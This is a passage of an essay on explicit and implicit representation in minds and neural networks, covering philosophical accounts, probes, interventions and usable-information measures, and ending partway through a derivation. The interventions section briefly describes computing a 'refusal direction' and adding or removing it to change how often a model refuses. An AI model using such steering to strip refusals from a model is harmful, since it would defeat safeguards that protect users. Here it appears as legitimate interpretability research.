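# Degrees of explicitness: explicit and implicit representation, and what a graded notion means for attributing content to machines

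## Content, the states that carry it and the processes that read it

Philosophers of mind, psychologists and computer scientists distinguish between explicit and implicit representation, two ways a system can hold information. Roughly, a system represents something explicitly when it holds the information in a form it can use as it stands, and implicitly when the information follows from what it holds but somebody, or some further process, still has to work it out. Researchers now apply both terms to artificial neural networks. Nobody designs these networks' internal states by hand, and it is often unclear what it would take for one of those states to represent anything.

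### One number in three notations

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr used numerals to illustrate a trade-off in representation. Decimal, binary and Roman notation can all represent the same number, but each makes different facts about it easy to read off. Marr concluded that any scheme of representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background, where it may be quite hard to recover.

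The decimal numeral 64 represents sixty-four as six tens and four ones, the binary numeral 1000000 represents it as one sixty-four and no smaller powers of two, and the Roman numeral LXIV represents it as fifty, plus ten, plus one less than five. Each numeral fixes the number completely, so every arithmetical fact about sixty-four follows from any of them, but a given fact can take much less work to get from one numeral than from another.

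| Question about the number | 64 | 1000000 | LXIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a power of two? | Keep halving; six halvings give 1, so yes | One 1 and then only zeros, so yes | Keep halving, as in decimal |
| Is it a multiple of five? | The last digit is neither 0 nor 5, so no | Divide by 101 (five) and look for a remainder | The last two signs are IV, so no |
| What is half of it? | Halve each digit: 32 | Delete the last zero: 100000 | Halve L, X and IV, then combine XXV, V and II into XXXII |

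No notation takes the least work on every row. The work also depends on the reader. A programmer who has often seen 64 recognizes it as a power of two without having to halve it repeatedly, while a child who has never heard of binary will read 1000000 as a million. So a claim that some fact is "easy to read off" a numeral is incomplete unless we specify who or what is reading it.

### Content, vehicle and reader

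The content of a state is what the state represents, which here is the number sixty-four. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, here a row of marks. A reader is any person or process that takes the state as input and uses the information in it, such as the programmer or the child.

Philosophers have long distinguished a representation's content from its vehicle, the state that carries the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) urges people who study neural networks to do the same, because they use the word "feature" sometimes for a component inside a model, such as a single unit, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. A report that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may therefore concern either what the model represents or which part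 of the model represents it, and different experiments test the two claims. Similarly, researchers can ask whether a language model represents the language of a passage at all and, if it does, which internal state carries that content. From here on, the standard example of a content will be "The passage is in Spanish".

"Representation" is also used loosely. Williams and colleagues note that the machine-learning literature sometimes applies the word to any intermediate pattern of activity in a network. In the stricter philosophical sense, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry content about something and thereby drive appropriate behaviour. The stricter sense is the one that matters here, because in the loose sense every state of every network is trivially a representation.

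The philosopher Pierre Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, also distinguishes the referent (the thing the vehicle is about) and the medium (the material that realises the vehicle, such as ink, silicon or nerve tissue). He warns that the content an interpreter or designer assigns to a vehicle may differ from the content its physical properties carry. This warning matters for networks, where an analyst who labels a state "Spanish" may have found one that responds to Romance languages in general, or to a handful of common Spanish words.

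This literature focuses more on the states that carry content than on the processes that read it, though some definitions include a reading process. Steiner quotes one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which explicit representation requires both a structured object in the functionally relevant place and some mechanism for reading it. In a neural network, the reader may be a later part of the same network or a separate model that an analyst has built, and a state that one reads easily may be useless to the other.

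### Three things called "explicit"

People use "explicit" for at least three different things in discussions of minds and machines, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The psychologists Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, count a fact as explicitly represented if a system has an internal state whose function is to indicate just that fact. They also require that the system can enter at least two states, one for the fact and another for its negation or for staying noncommittal. They take the word "explicit" from ordinary speech, in which someone who calls a man a bachelor says explicitly that he is a bachelor and conveys only implicitly that he is male and unmarried.

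Knowledge is explicit when its owner can report it or is conscious of it. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives human examples. Brain circuits adjust a person's posture and breathing without the person having access to the process, whereas a person can describe, control and reason with a plan about where to go shopping. The research paper behind the essay, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looks for a counterpart in language models.

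Reasoning written out in words is explicit in the everyday sense that the words state it. Many current language models write pages of intermediate text before they answer. That text is output that the model also takes back in as input, and it is distinct from the internal states that produced it. A model might translate a Spanish passage correctly, relying throughout on a state that carries "this is Spanish", and write nothing about the language. It might also write "the passage is in Spanish" without the sentence affecting anything it does next.

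What follows concerns explicitly represented content. Reports and written reasoning enter only as evidence about it.

The difference between explicit representation and explicit knowledge is easiest to see in people. In studies of subliminal perception, an experimenter flashes a word such as "butter" too briefly for subjects to notice. When subjects are then asked to name milk products, they list butter more often than they would have without the flash, but they do not name it when asked which word the experimenter flashed. Dienes and Perner suggest that these subjects explicitly represent the kind of stimulus, the word "butter", but not the fact that an event of that kind took place.

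Steiner thinks more generally that the contents at work in priming and implicit learning, and more debatably in blindsight (where patients with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing), are probably explicitly represented although the person does not explicitly know them. Most of what the visual system processes never becomes conscious either. As he puts it, a representation in the system need not be a representation for the system. His view depends on his definition of explicitness, which requires a distinct structure with the function of carrying the content, regardless of how widely the system can use it. Someone who measures explicitness by availability might rate the flashed word as somewhat less explicit because it influences so little, but that rating would not depend on whether the word was conscious.

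### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers choose the training procedure, and the procedure determines the weights, so people can build a network without knowing what it has learned. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same between inputs. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input, and they change when the input does. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer uses its own weights to combine the activations from the previous layer, then passes on the result. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations.

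The difference between weights and activations roughly matches the difference between stored and occurrent content. Occurrent content is active in the system now, while stored content remains in the weights or some other memory until something uses it. Steiner makes this distinction for brains, where a pattern of firing carries a content at a given moment and the connections between neurons store many contents, superimposed in the same physical structure.

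Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own list of numbers. This running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, describe it as a shared communication channel. Two kinds of block read from it and write to it in every layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions in the text. The other kind, called MLP blocks (for "multi-layer perceptron"), transform the list at each position separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on arrival at layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

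$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The plus signs mean that each block adds its result to the stream rather than replacing what was there, so the stream at any layer equals the original list for the token plus everything the blocks have added so far. Layer 20 can still read what layer 5 wrote, unless a block in between has cancelled it. Each block is therefore a reader in the sense given above, and activity in the stream is a natural place to look for vehicles.

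Researchers disagree about what a single vehicle looks like. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object that are called "features". One is the individual neuron, which early work studied, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Another is a direction, which much later work studies. If the stream holds $d$ numbers per token, those numbers fix a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a content may correspond to how far the point lies along some line through that space, which need not coincide with any one neuron. A third is an element of a learned dictionary. These elements are also directions, and an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder finds them by rewriting each pattern of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. The fourth is a component of a circuit, a subnetwork that produces a particular behaviour.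 Barez and colleagues treat the idea that contents correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples.

Two tools do most of the experimental work. A probe is a small model that an analyst trains to predict some property from a network's activations. To build one for Spanish, the analyst runs a few thousand labelled passages through the network, saves the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and leaves the network's own weights alone. A linear probe then fits one number $w_i$ for each activation, and a constant $b$, so that

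$$p(\text{Spanish}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 for Spanish passages and near 0 for the rest. The product $w \cdot h$ is just a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe does well on passages it has not met before, the activations contain the information, and a weighted sum is enough to get it out. Probes of this sort have recovered parts of speech, syntactic structure and sentence length. Success leaves open whether any part of the network itself reads what the probe reads.

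An intervention changes the activations during a run, and the rest of the network then computes from the changed values. The simplest version, steering, adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the stream, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, from work by Arditi and colleagues. The direction is the average of the activations on prompts that a model refuses minus the average on matched prompts that it answers. Measuring how far a new prompt's activations lie along this direction helps to locate information related to refusal. Adding or removing the direction tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it, and such changes can strongly alter how often the model refuses. A swap is a more specific intervention, in which the analyst replaces one content with another, such as "Spanish" with "French", and checks which outputs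 change to match.

A consistent effect is evidence that the altered state influences the behaviour, but it does not explain how. Barez and colleagues caution that an added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

### What presence leaves open

Barez and colleagues report that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue a wide range of information present in network activations. They urge care about what to conclude from its presence, and the Spanish passage shows why. The letters on the page are almost enough to determine which language the passage is in. The network computes each layer from the one before, so later layers can't contain more information about the passage than the text did, though they can change its form. If presence were enough for explicit representation, the raw text would explicitly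 represent everything that anyone could work out from it, and the numeral LXIV would explicitly represent that sixty-four is a power of two.

The mere presence of information in a system is too easy a condition to meet, so an account of explicit representation has to add something. Some philosophers require a distinct vehicle of the right form, while others require that the information be readily available to the system's own processes. What more must hold before we say that a network explicitly represents the information it contains, and can a network meet that further condition to a greater or lesser degree?

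## From a yes-or-no distinction to a continuum

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that the further condition concerns structure, and that a system either meets it or doesn't. Both defended the classical computational theory of mind, on which thinking consists of operations on inner symbols, much as a computer program operates on strings of characters. On their view, a system explicitly represents a content when it contains a distinct physical unit that encodes the content through its syntax. "Syntax" here means the symbol's form, or whatever a process can respond to without using the symbol's meaning. A pocket calculator adds 6 and 4 by responding to the forms of the two inputs, and it gets the right answer because its designers matched its operations on those forms to the facts about numbers.

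### Symbols as the test

Steiner quotes definitions from Pylyshyn and Fodor. Pylyshyn counts rules as explicitly encoded if and only if some mapping connects the rules, written in a standard notation, with physical states of the system. Fodor's definition is more specific. He defines explicit encoding as encoding by the "syntactical" or intrinsic features of a mental representation, which it has regardless of how the rest of the system treats it. The form of a complex symbol depends only on its parts and their arrangement, so two symbols with the same form play the same role wherever they occur.

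That makes the distinction yes-or-no. Suppose a translation program keeps a record for each passage, with a language field that contains the string "Spanish". An engineer can print the record and read the string. If somebody deletes it, the program may still be able to work out the language from the letters of the passage, but it no longer represents the language explicitly. There is no intermediate case, because half of the string is a different string. A program that needs an hour to find the record represents the language as explicitly as one that finds it at once.

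Dennett gave a well-known example in which explicit representation is missing. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This fairly described how the rival played, but none of the rival program's symbols meant that it should get its queen out early. On the structural view, the program tends to move its queen early but does not explicitly represent that it should.

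Fodor also tied explicitness to causation, under the motto "No intentional causation without explicit representation". He held that if a thought helps produce behaviour because of what it is about, the system must contain a symbol with that content. He restricted this to contents active at the time and exempted some rules. A system that had to look up a further rule before it could apply any rule would never get started, so some of its rules have to be built into it.

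Steiner thinks the motto claims too much. Neuroscientists have found no neurons or stable groups of neurons that are each dedicated to a single content. Contents stored in a network's connections also shape what it does, although no symbols in the network express them. He distinguishes three ways to store contents. In local storage, each content has its own vehicle, which carries no other content. In distributed storage, a content occupies a pattern over many units. In superpositional storage, the patterns overlap so heavily that the same units carry several contents at once.

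Four weights are enough to show superposition at work. Suppose a very small network has to recall countries from their capitals. The activations (1, 1) stand for Madrid and (1, −1) for Paris, and the outputs (4, 2) and (2, 6) stand for Spain and France. A standard recipe for storing both pairs multiplies each output by its input and adds the results:

$$W=\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

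When the input is Madrid, the outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2, which stand for Spain. When it is Paris, they are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6, which stand for France. Every weight contributes to both answers, so setting any one of them to zero makes both wrong. No separate part of the network carries "Madrid is in Spain", so on the structural view the fact is not explicitly represented. But the network needs only four multiplications and two additions to use the fact, so this classification will seem odd to anyone who cares how readily a system can use its information.

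### Kirsh and the model of the written word

In his 1990 paper *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that we expect explicit information to look like a symbol because we model explicitness on written words. Written words have four properties that shape this expectation: a word has a definite location on the page, it can move to another sentence and keep its meaning, it has a definite meaning, and anyone who knows the language can grasp that meaning immediately, without translation or interpretation.

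Printed words in a familiar language have all four properties, so we rarely notice that the properties are different. Other representations have only some of them. A message in a cipher has a location, its signs can move about, and each has a definite meaning, but a reader without the key gets nothing from it. In the numerals of the previous section, a digit's meaning changes when it moves. The 6 in 64 contributes sixty, but if we move it one place to the right it contributes six, yet a practised reader takes in either numeral at once. A face is recognizable at a glance even though no single spot in the image carries the person's identity. Even when the words are ordinary, their meaning may not be readily available. Kirsh gives the example "Police police police police police", a grammatical English sentence (police whom other police police themselves police police) that hardly anyone understands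 on first reading.

Kirsh concluded that our intuitions about explicitness are confused and even inconsistent, because they draw on properties that can conflict. When these properties conflict, he gave priority to availability, writing that explicitness "really concerns how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved", or otherwise put to use.

Structure alone doesn't make information explicit. Kirsh describes computation as the process of making implicit information explicit, and gives the example of getting 5 from ∛125. Both expressions are well-formed symbols with a definite location, and both refer to the number five. If that were enough to make the number explicit, a person would gain nothing by working out the cube root. The gain is that the reader has less work left to do before using the number.

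He then replaced the four properties of words with four conditions that refer to a reader, which Steiner lists. First, the system must be able to tell vehicles apart easily. They need not have separate locations, just as a listener can follow one voice in a room where several people are talking. Second, identifying a symbol's form and meaning must be trivial. An ambiguous word can meet this condition if the context settles its sense at once. Third, the system must be able to read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol must fit within the reader's attention span. Fourth, the processes that a symbol sets off in constant time determine which information it carries explicitly.

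In computer science, a procedure runs in constant time if the number of steps it takes stays below some fixed limit, however large the input. Checking whether a number is a multiple of five means reading the last digit of its decimal numeral, which takes no longer for two thousand digits than for two. Checking whether a number is a power of two means confirming that its binary numeral has only zeros after the first digit, which takes longer the longer the numeral is. By Kirsh's test, a decimal numeral explicitly represents whether its number is a multiple of five, while a binary numeral falls a little short of explicitly representing whether its number is a power of two. The limit on attention span helps explain why the second fact seemed explicit, since the seven digits of 1000000 fit in one glance.

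The constant-time test has weaknesses too. A procedure that always takes a billion steps runs in constant time, so it passes. Transformers send every token through the same number of layers whatever the content, so the test can't distinguish one content from another in them without some refinement.

Constant time is also a yes-or-no criterion, so on its own it would only move the sharp line from structure to processing. The continuum comes from the amount of processing required. In a 2003 encyclopedia article, Kirsh says that how explicitly a representation encodes information is related to how much computation it takes to recover or use it. The less computation a particular creature needs to extract the information from the representation, the more explicit the information is for that creature. "The fifth root of 3,125" gives the number five less explicitly than "5" does, and "the seventeenth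 root of 762,939,453,125" gives it less explicitly still. The three differ much less in explicitness for someone who has memorized the powers of five.

Kirsh also sets a lower limit on the scale. If recovering some information would take too much computation, a system may not represent it at all, even implicitly. The product of two very large primes determines both primes, but someone who has only the product may have no practical way to find them. This partly answers the worry about raw text, since most of the facts that a text determines either take a lot of computation to extract or are out of reach for a given reader.

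### Does the ordinary distinction need replacing?

In 1995 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley replied that Kirsh had failed to show that our use of "explicit" and "implicit" is seriously confused or inconsistent. He also thought that constant time was much too strict a test, because it would imply that virtually no sentence of natural language represents anything explicitly. Longer sentences take longer to read, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. Yet if anything explicitly represents that the passage is in Spanish, surely the sentence "The passage is in Spanish" does. Hadley offered definitions designed to preserve most of our firm judgements about clear cases, and he argued that under these definitions the dispute between classicists and connectionists (who model the mind with networks rather than symbols) remains meaningful.

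The objection that the criterion is too strict is a good one, but it applies only to the cut-off between explicit and implicit. If explicitness falls as the effort needed to extract the content rises, a short sentence in the reader's own language is highly explicit, a long legal clause is less so, and Kirsh's police sentence is less explicit than we would expect from its length. This seems about right, and we don't have to decide which of them are "really" explicit.

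His defence of ordinary usage does bear on the graded notion, but only to a limited extent. If our intuitions were inconsistent, we would have to revise them, and adopting a continuum would be one obvious way to do so. If they are consistent, we can keep the yes-or-no distinction, and a continuum is justified only if it explains something. But a coherent yes-or-no distinction doesn't exclude a graded one. Doctors say whether a patient has a fever, and they also record the temperature. The graded notion explains why two representations of the same number differ in what a reader can quickly do with them. The structural view doesn't explain this difference when both are well-formed symbols.

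### Two dimensions

In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), the philosopher Andy Clark thought that both sides in the dispute over inner symbols had misunderstood what a symbol is. He wrote that classicists "worship in the presence" of inner symbols and connectionists celebrate their absence, but that neither has said clearly what it means for a symbol to be present. Drawing on Kirsh and David Chalmers, he argued that a code can't be separated from the processes that use it, so whether a state contains a structured code depends partly on what the system can do with that state.

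In a passage that Steiner quotes, Clark also recasts the continuum from implicit to explicit as a space with two dimensions. These are how easily a system can use the information and how many kinds of use it can make of it. Kirsh's measure of effort doesn't appear to include the second, since information can be extremely easy to use for one purpose and useless for every other.

Two people can know their bank card PINs in different ways. Ana enters hers without hesitation, but she can say it aloud only by miming the keystrokes and watching where her finger goes. Ben never remembers his directly. He knows it is his mother's birth year backwards and works it out each time, and then he can type it, say it, write it down or check whether it is even. It is unclear whose PIN is more explicitly represented, because Ana's is easier to use at a cash machine but Ben's is useful for more things.

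We can make the relation between the two dimensions more exact. Let $T$ be a set of tasks and $c(t)$ the cost of using the content for task $t$. For a given budget $k$, the variety of use is the number of tasks that the content can serve within the budget:

$$V(k)=\#\{t\in T : c(t)\le k\}$$

Suppose typing takes Ana 1 unit of effort and three other tasks take her 20 each, while all four take Ben 5 each. With a limit of 2 units per task, Ana can do one task and Ben none. With a limit of 10, Ana can still do only one, but Ben can do all four. With a limit of 20, both can do all four. The ranking depends on the limit, so no single number for each person can reproduce it. Any two states can be compared on a single scale, but in Clark's space one state is clearly more explicit than another only if it rates at least as high on both dimensions and higher on one.

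The formula also shows that the dimensions aren't fully independent. With unlimited processing, any content that the system can recover at all will serve every task it is relevant to. Variety is therefore informative only once we have fixed a limit on processing and a set of tasks.

The main benefit of this change is that states without symbol-like parts can count as explicit. Suppose the information that a passage is in Spanish is spread over every number in a layer's activations, so that no neuron or group of neurons stands for Spanish. If a weighted sum recovers it, and later blocks use it to choose vocabulary, punctuation and spelling, the state scores well on both dimensions. On the structural view, the state would not explicitly represent the language unless somebody found syntactic structure in it. However, Steiner notes that Fodor, in a footnote, allowed that any property of a symbol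 that figures in causal laws might realise its syntax. Read generously, this would let some distributed patterns count as explicit, but also make the structural view much less distinctive.

Availability is also central to an essay on explicitness by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment and posts as tsvibt (2023). He defines an element of a mind as explicit when it is available to relate to other elements when suitable, and says that elements can be more or less explicit. His main examples come from the history of mathematics. Georg Cantor made infinite sequences of arbitrary choices in his proofs without noticing that they required a special assumption. Nobody could relate this assumption to other ideas until Ernst Zermelo formulated it as the axiom of choice. Mathematicians could then ask which theorems depended on it, and some could reject it.

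Benson-Tilsen distinguishes explicitness, which is the ability of elements to work together, from what he calls coherence, which is their actually doing so. A book's index, for example, performs no new task by itself, but it makes some new tasks feasible. The distinction resembles the one between content that a system could use and content that it is using.

He also considers the "proportional explicitness" of an element, which is the share of the other elements in a mind that it is available to relate to. This is close to Clark's variety of use, divided by a total. Measuring it requires a way to count the elements of a mind, which he doesn't supply. His claim that making an element available in one way tends to make it available in others too is more promising, because it is testable. If that held strictly, Clark's two dimensions would nearly be one dimension, and people like Ana would be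 rare.

One of Benson-Tilsen's examples challenges the structural view in a different way. A student can learn a formula from advanced mathematics and define every term in it, yet have no idea what it is for. The written formula is as explicit as a symbol can be, but it connects with almost nothing for the student, so Benson-Tilsen counts it as only partly explicit.

### A structural condition with degrees

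In *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, Martínez and Ezquerro (1998) argue that we don't have to choose between structure and process. They propose three conditions for explicit information that keep a structural requirement, and they treat explicitness as a continuous dimension. Roughly, something of the right kind has to be there, and it can then be more or less explicit. They also criticize earlier accounts for having little contact with psychology, and draw on two bodies of research to make up for it.

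The first comes from the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who proposed that children repeatedly redescribe what they know. A skill starts out as a procedure for one task, and nothing else in the child's mind can use its parts. Redescription then puts the same knowledge into a form that other processes can use. Later the child can become aware of this knowledge and eventually put it into words.

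In one of Annette Karmiloff-Smith's best-known experiments, children had to balance blocks on a narrow bar, and some blocks had a hidden weight at one end. Children of about four balanced most of the blocks by feel, shifting each one until it stayed put. Children of about six did worse. They placed every block at its middle, and when a weighted one fell off, they tended to declare that it couldn't balance. By about eight, children could balance both kinds. The usual explanation is that the six-year-olds had formed a general idea that things balance in the middle, which they could apply to any block. Their knowledge had become available for more uses, but for a while this made them worse at the original task. So performance on one task is a poor guide to explicitness, even for the knowledge that the task uses.

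Karmiloff-Smith's account is at best suggestive evidence for a continuum. She described a small number of discrete levels, and the later ones also concern awareness and speech, which belong to explicit knowledge rather than explicit representation. The first step matters most here because it happens before the child can report anything. It turns a procedure whose parts are inaccessible into a form that other processes can use. This shows that there is room between "used in one procedure" and "fully explicit", which the yes-or-no view has no obvious way to describe.

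The second body of research is a set of experiments on learning without awareness, which the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John reviewed in 1994. In a typical study, participants see strings of letters such as "aaba" that follow hidden rules. They then judge whether new strings follow the rules, and do better than chance, though they can't state the rules. Shanks and St. John pointed out that participants often remember pairs and triples of letters, can report some of them, and could use them to sort the strings. If that is how they do it, they may not represent the rules at all, even implicitly, but represent some simpler facts about letters fairly explicitly. We therefore have to identify which content explains the performance before we can place that content on the scale of explicitness.

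### Access, vehicles and time

Steiner accepts much of the case against Fodor but still rejects the process view. His first objection is that it is a theory of cognitive accessibility presented as a theory of representation. How easily a system can use a content, and for how many purposes, depends on the system's abilities, whereas the original question was how the content is physically present.

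This is partly a dispute about the word "explicit". If it has to name a property of vehicles taken by themselves, Steiner is right. But many properties depend on two things. Whether grass is digestible depends on both the grass and the animal, and we still count digestibility as a property of grass. The comparison of numerals suggests that explicitness may be similar. The objection still matters for networks, because learning that a model can readily use the fact that a passage is in Spanish doesn't tell us which state carries that fact. An account of availability therefore can't replace the search for a vehicle.

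He adds that the process view wrongly denies explicitness to contents inside specialized modules, which only a few processes can reach. This objection applies to the demand for variety.

The objection from time is more serious. Steiner distinguishes information that is accessible at a given moment from information that is being accessed at that moment. Someone who knows that Madrid is in Spain but is thinking about lunch could recall the fact instantly. If explicitness is just ready availability, the fact counts as explicitly represented both then and when the person is answering a geography question. But the brain is doing different things in the two cases, and a theory of representation should account for the difference.

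The four-weight network illustrates his point. Before any input arrives, "Madrid is in Spain" is stored only in the weights, along with the corresponding fact about Paris. When the network receives the pattern for Madrid, it produces the activations (4, 2), and it then briefly has an occurrent state that stands for Spain. Both the stored fact and the resulting state may take little computation to use, so a measure of availability alone could give them the same score and fail to reflect that the state occurred.

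By Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents a content at a time if and only if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content in the system at that time. The structure needs no symbol-like syntax and may have gaps or shifting boundaries. "Distinct" means that the structure as a whole carries one content. A neuron can take part in many vehicles, and a vehicle may share all of its parts with various others, as long as no single other vehicle is active in exactly the same parts. Differences in timing and in connections to the rest of the system can help to tell vehicles apart. Steiner excludes total overlap, so contents stored together in weights don't count as explicitly represented.

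The views give different answers in some simple cases:

| Case | Structural view | Ease and variety | Distinct vehicle, active now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string "Spanish" in a record that many routines are reading | Explicit | Easy, many uses | Explicit |
| A pattern over a whole layer, with no symbol-like parts, that many later blocks read | Not explicit | Easy, many uses | Explicit, unless another active content has exactly the same vehicle |
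| "Madrid is in Spain" in the four weights, with no input | Not explicit | Easy; the number of uses depends on the rest of the network | Not explicit |
| An active symbol that only one process can read | Explicit | Easy, few uses | Explicit |

Steiner disagrees with the process view on the third case, and he has a point. To address it, we can ask whether a content is occurrent or stored, and separately how easily and widely the system can use it. The two answers can vary independently. A stored fact may be quick to recall or almost impossible to retrieve, and an active state may feed one process or fifty. The objection therefore counts against treating availability as the whole of explicitness, but not against the idea that availability comes in degrees. The same is true of his complaint about access and vehicles. Steiner himself allows that ease and variety might be good criteria for a different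 question, that of which information the system explicitly knows.

### Can we find the vehicle without looking at the process?

Steiner's definition starts with the vehicle and treats what the system does with it as a separate question. The philosopher Hugh Clapin (1999) had already questioned whether the two can be separated in *What, exactly, is explicitness?*, a reply to Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie. They had proposed that conscious experience consists of the brain's explicit vehicles, whatever further processes use them, and they counted patterns of activation as explicit and patterns of connection weights as inexplicit. Clapin argued that we can't determine which representations are explicit without appealing to process, and that their theory of vehicles is therefore a theory of processes.

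In the small network, the weights 3, 1, 4 and −2 are as physically real as the activations 4 and 2, and the two lists look much alike when printed. The natural reason to call only the activations explicit is that later parts of the network take them as input, while the weights only determine what happens to inputs. But this describes only what happens when the network runs. A program that copies the network to another computer takes the weights as input and does not use the activations.

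Steiner could reply that he rules out weights because they overlap, not because they are unavailable. But this doesn't help him much, because to know that four weights carry two overlapping contents, we have to know what they do when Madrid or Paris is the input. His own account of how to identify a vehicle also relies on process. He says that among the neurons that are firing, we pick out the vehicle whose functional role best mirrors, or approximates, the role that goes with the content.

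Clapin's argument is evidence against Fodor's appeal to intrinsic form and against any attempt to identify explicit vehicles by inspection alone. It doesn't by itself establish a continuum, because someone could hold that a vehicle is explicit if at least one process reads it and inexplicit otherwise. But Clapin goes further in a line that Steiner quotes, making explicitness depend on whether the information is available to "various processes in the system". Since the number of processes can vary, it is hard to avoid treating explicitness as a matter of degree.

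Degrees are hard to keep out of Steiner's definition too. For example, one direction in a model's activations might be active for nearly all Spanish passages and a few Portuguese ones, and have mostly the right effects on later layers for Spanish. Another might respond to about half the Spanish passages and a good deal of Italian. The first fits the role of "The passage is in Spanish" better than the second, and we could easily describe a series of cases between them. The definition gives a yes or a no for each, but that answer depends on how well the direction fits the role, which is a matter of degree.

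## Ease of use: measuring what it costs to recover content

If explicitness comes in degrees, we need a way to measure how much computation it takes to recover a content from a state. Kirsh's constant-time test can't measure this inside a transformer, because every token goes through the same number of layers. If a model has 40 layers and the residual stream carries a content after layer 10, the model can only use it in that pass within the next 30 layers. So every content that the model can use in one pass meets the test, whether recovering it takes a single weighted sum or a dozen blocks.

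We could instead count the layers between a state and the first block that uses its content. This measure is very coarse, because one MLP block can contain thousands of units, and content takes one layer whether it needs two of them or two thousand. The number of steps does vary when a model writes intermediate text, because each new token takes another pass. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) mention in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this difference between fixed and variable depth may matter for information in machine learning. But counting passes doesn't help us compare two states within the same pass.

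### The same bit in three codes

Suppose half the passages in a collection are in Spanish, and let $z$ be 1 for those passages and 0 for the rest. A network could store $z$ in many ways. In the direct code, one activation equals $z$ and another is a random bit $r$ that is independent of the passage. In the exclusive-or code, one activation is $r$ and the other is $r \oplus z$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive-or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.

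| $z$ | $r$ | Direct code $(z, r)$ | Exclusive-or code $(r, r \oplus z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In the exclusive-or code, each of the two activations is 1 half the time whatever the language, so neither alone helps identify it. The two differ exactly when the passage is in Spanish, so knowing both is enough to tell whether it is. The parity code extends this to eight activations. Seven are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network sets the eighth so that the number of ones is odd for Spanish passages and even for all others. Knowing any seven of the eight therefore doesn't help someone tell whether the passage is in Spanish.

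The standard measure of how much a state $S$ reveals about a variable $Z$ is mutual information,

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the initial uncertainty about $Z$ in bits, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $S$ and can compute anything. Here the initial uncertainty is 1 bit and all three codes remove it, so the mutual information is 1 bit in each case. For the direct and exclusive-or codes it could hardly be otherwise. Anyone can turn one into the other and back again, and an invertible recoding never changes mutual information.

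Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that when mutual information is the measure, raw data are always at least as good as any representation computed from them. Mutual information can show that a content is present, but it doesn't measure how hard that content is to extract.

### What a limited reader can extract

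Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with a stated family of readers, $\mathcal{V}$. Each reader $f$ takes a state $s$ and returns a probability for each possible value of $z$. The usable information is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid S), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid S) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[s](z)\right].$$

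The quantity inside the brackets is the log loss. It is 0 if the reader gave the true answer a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. So $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid S)$ is the lowest average loss that readers in the family can reach, or approach arbitrarily closely, when they have the state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing)$ is the same quantity when they don't. The family must include readers that ignore the state, so the difference is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

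Like the linear probe described earlier, a linear reader computes a score $t = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b$ and turns it into a probability that the passage is in Spanish. With the direct code, the reader can bring its loss as close to zero as we like by putting a large enough weight on the first activation and none on the second, so linear readers extract the whole bit.

With the exclusive-or code, the reader needs high scores for the Spanish states (0, 1) and (1, 0), and low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But whatever the weights are,

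$$t(0,1) + t(1,0) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = t(0,0) + t(1,1).$$

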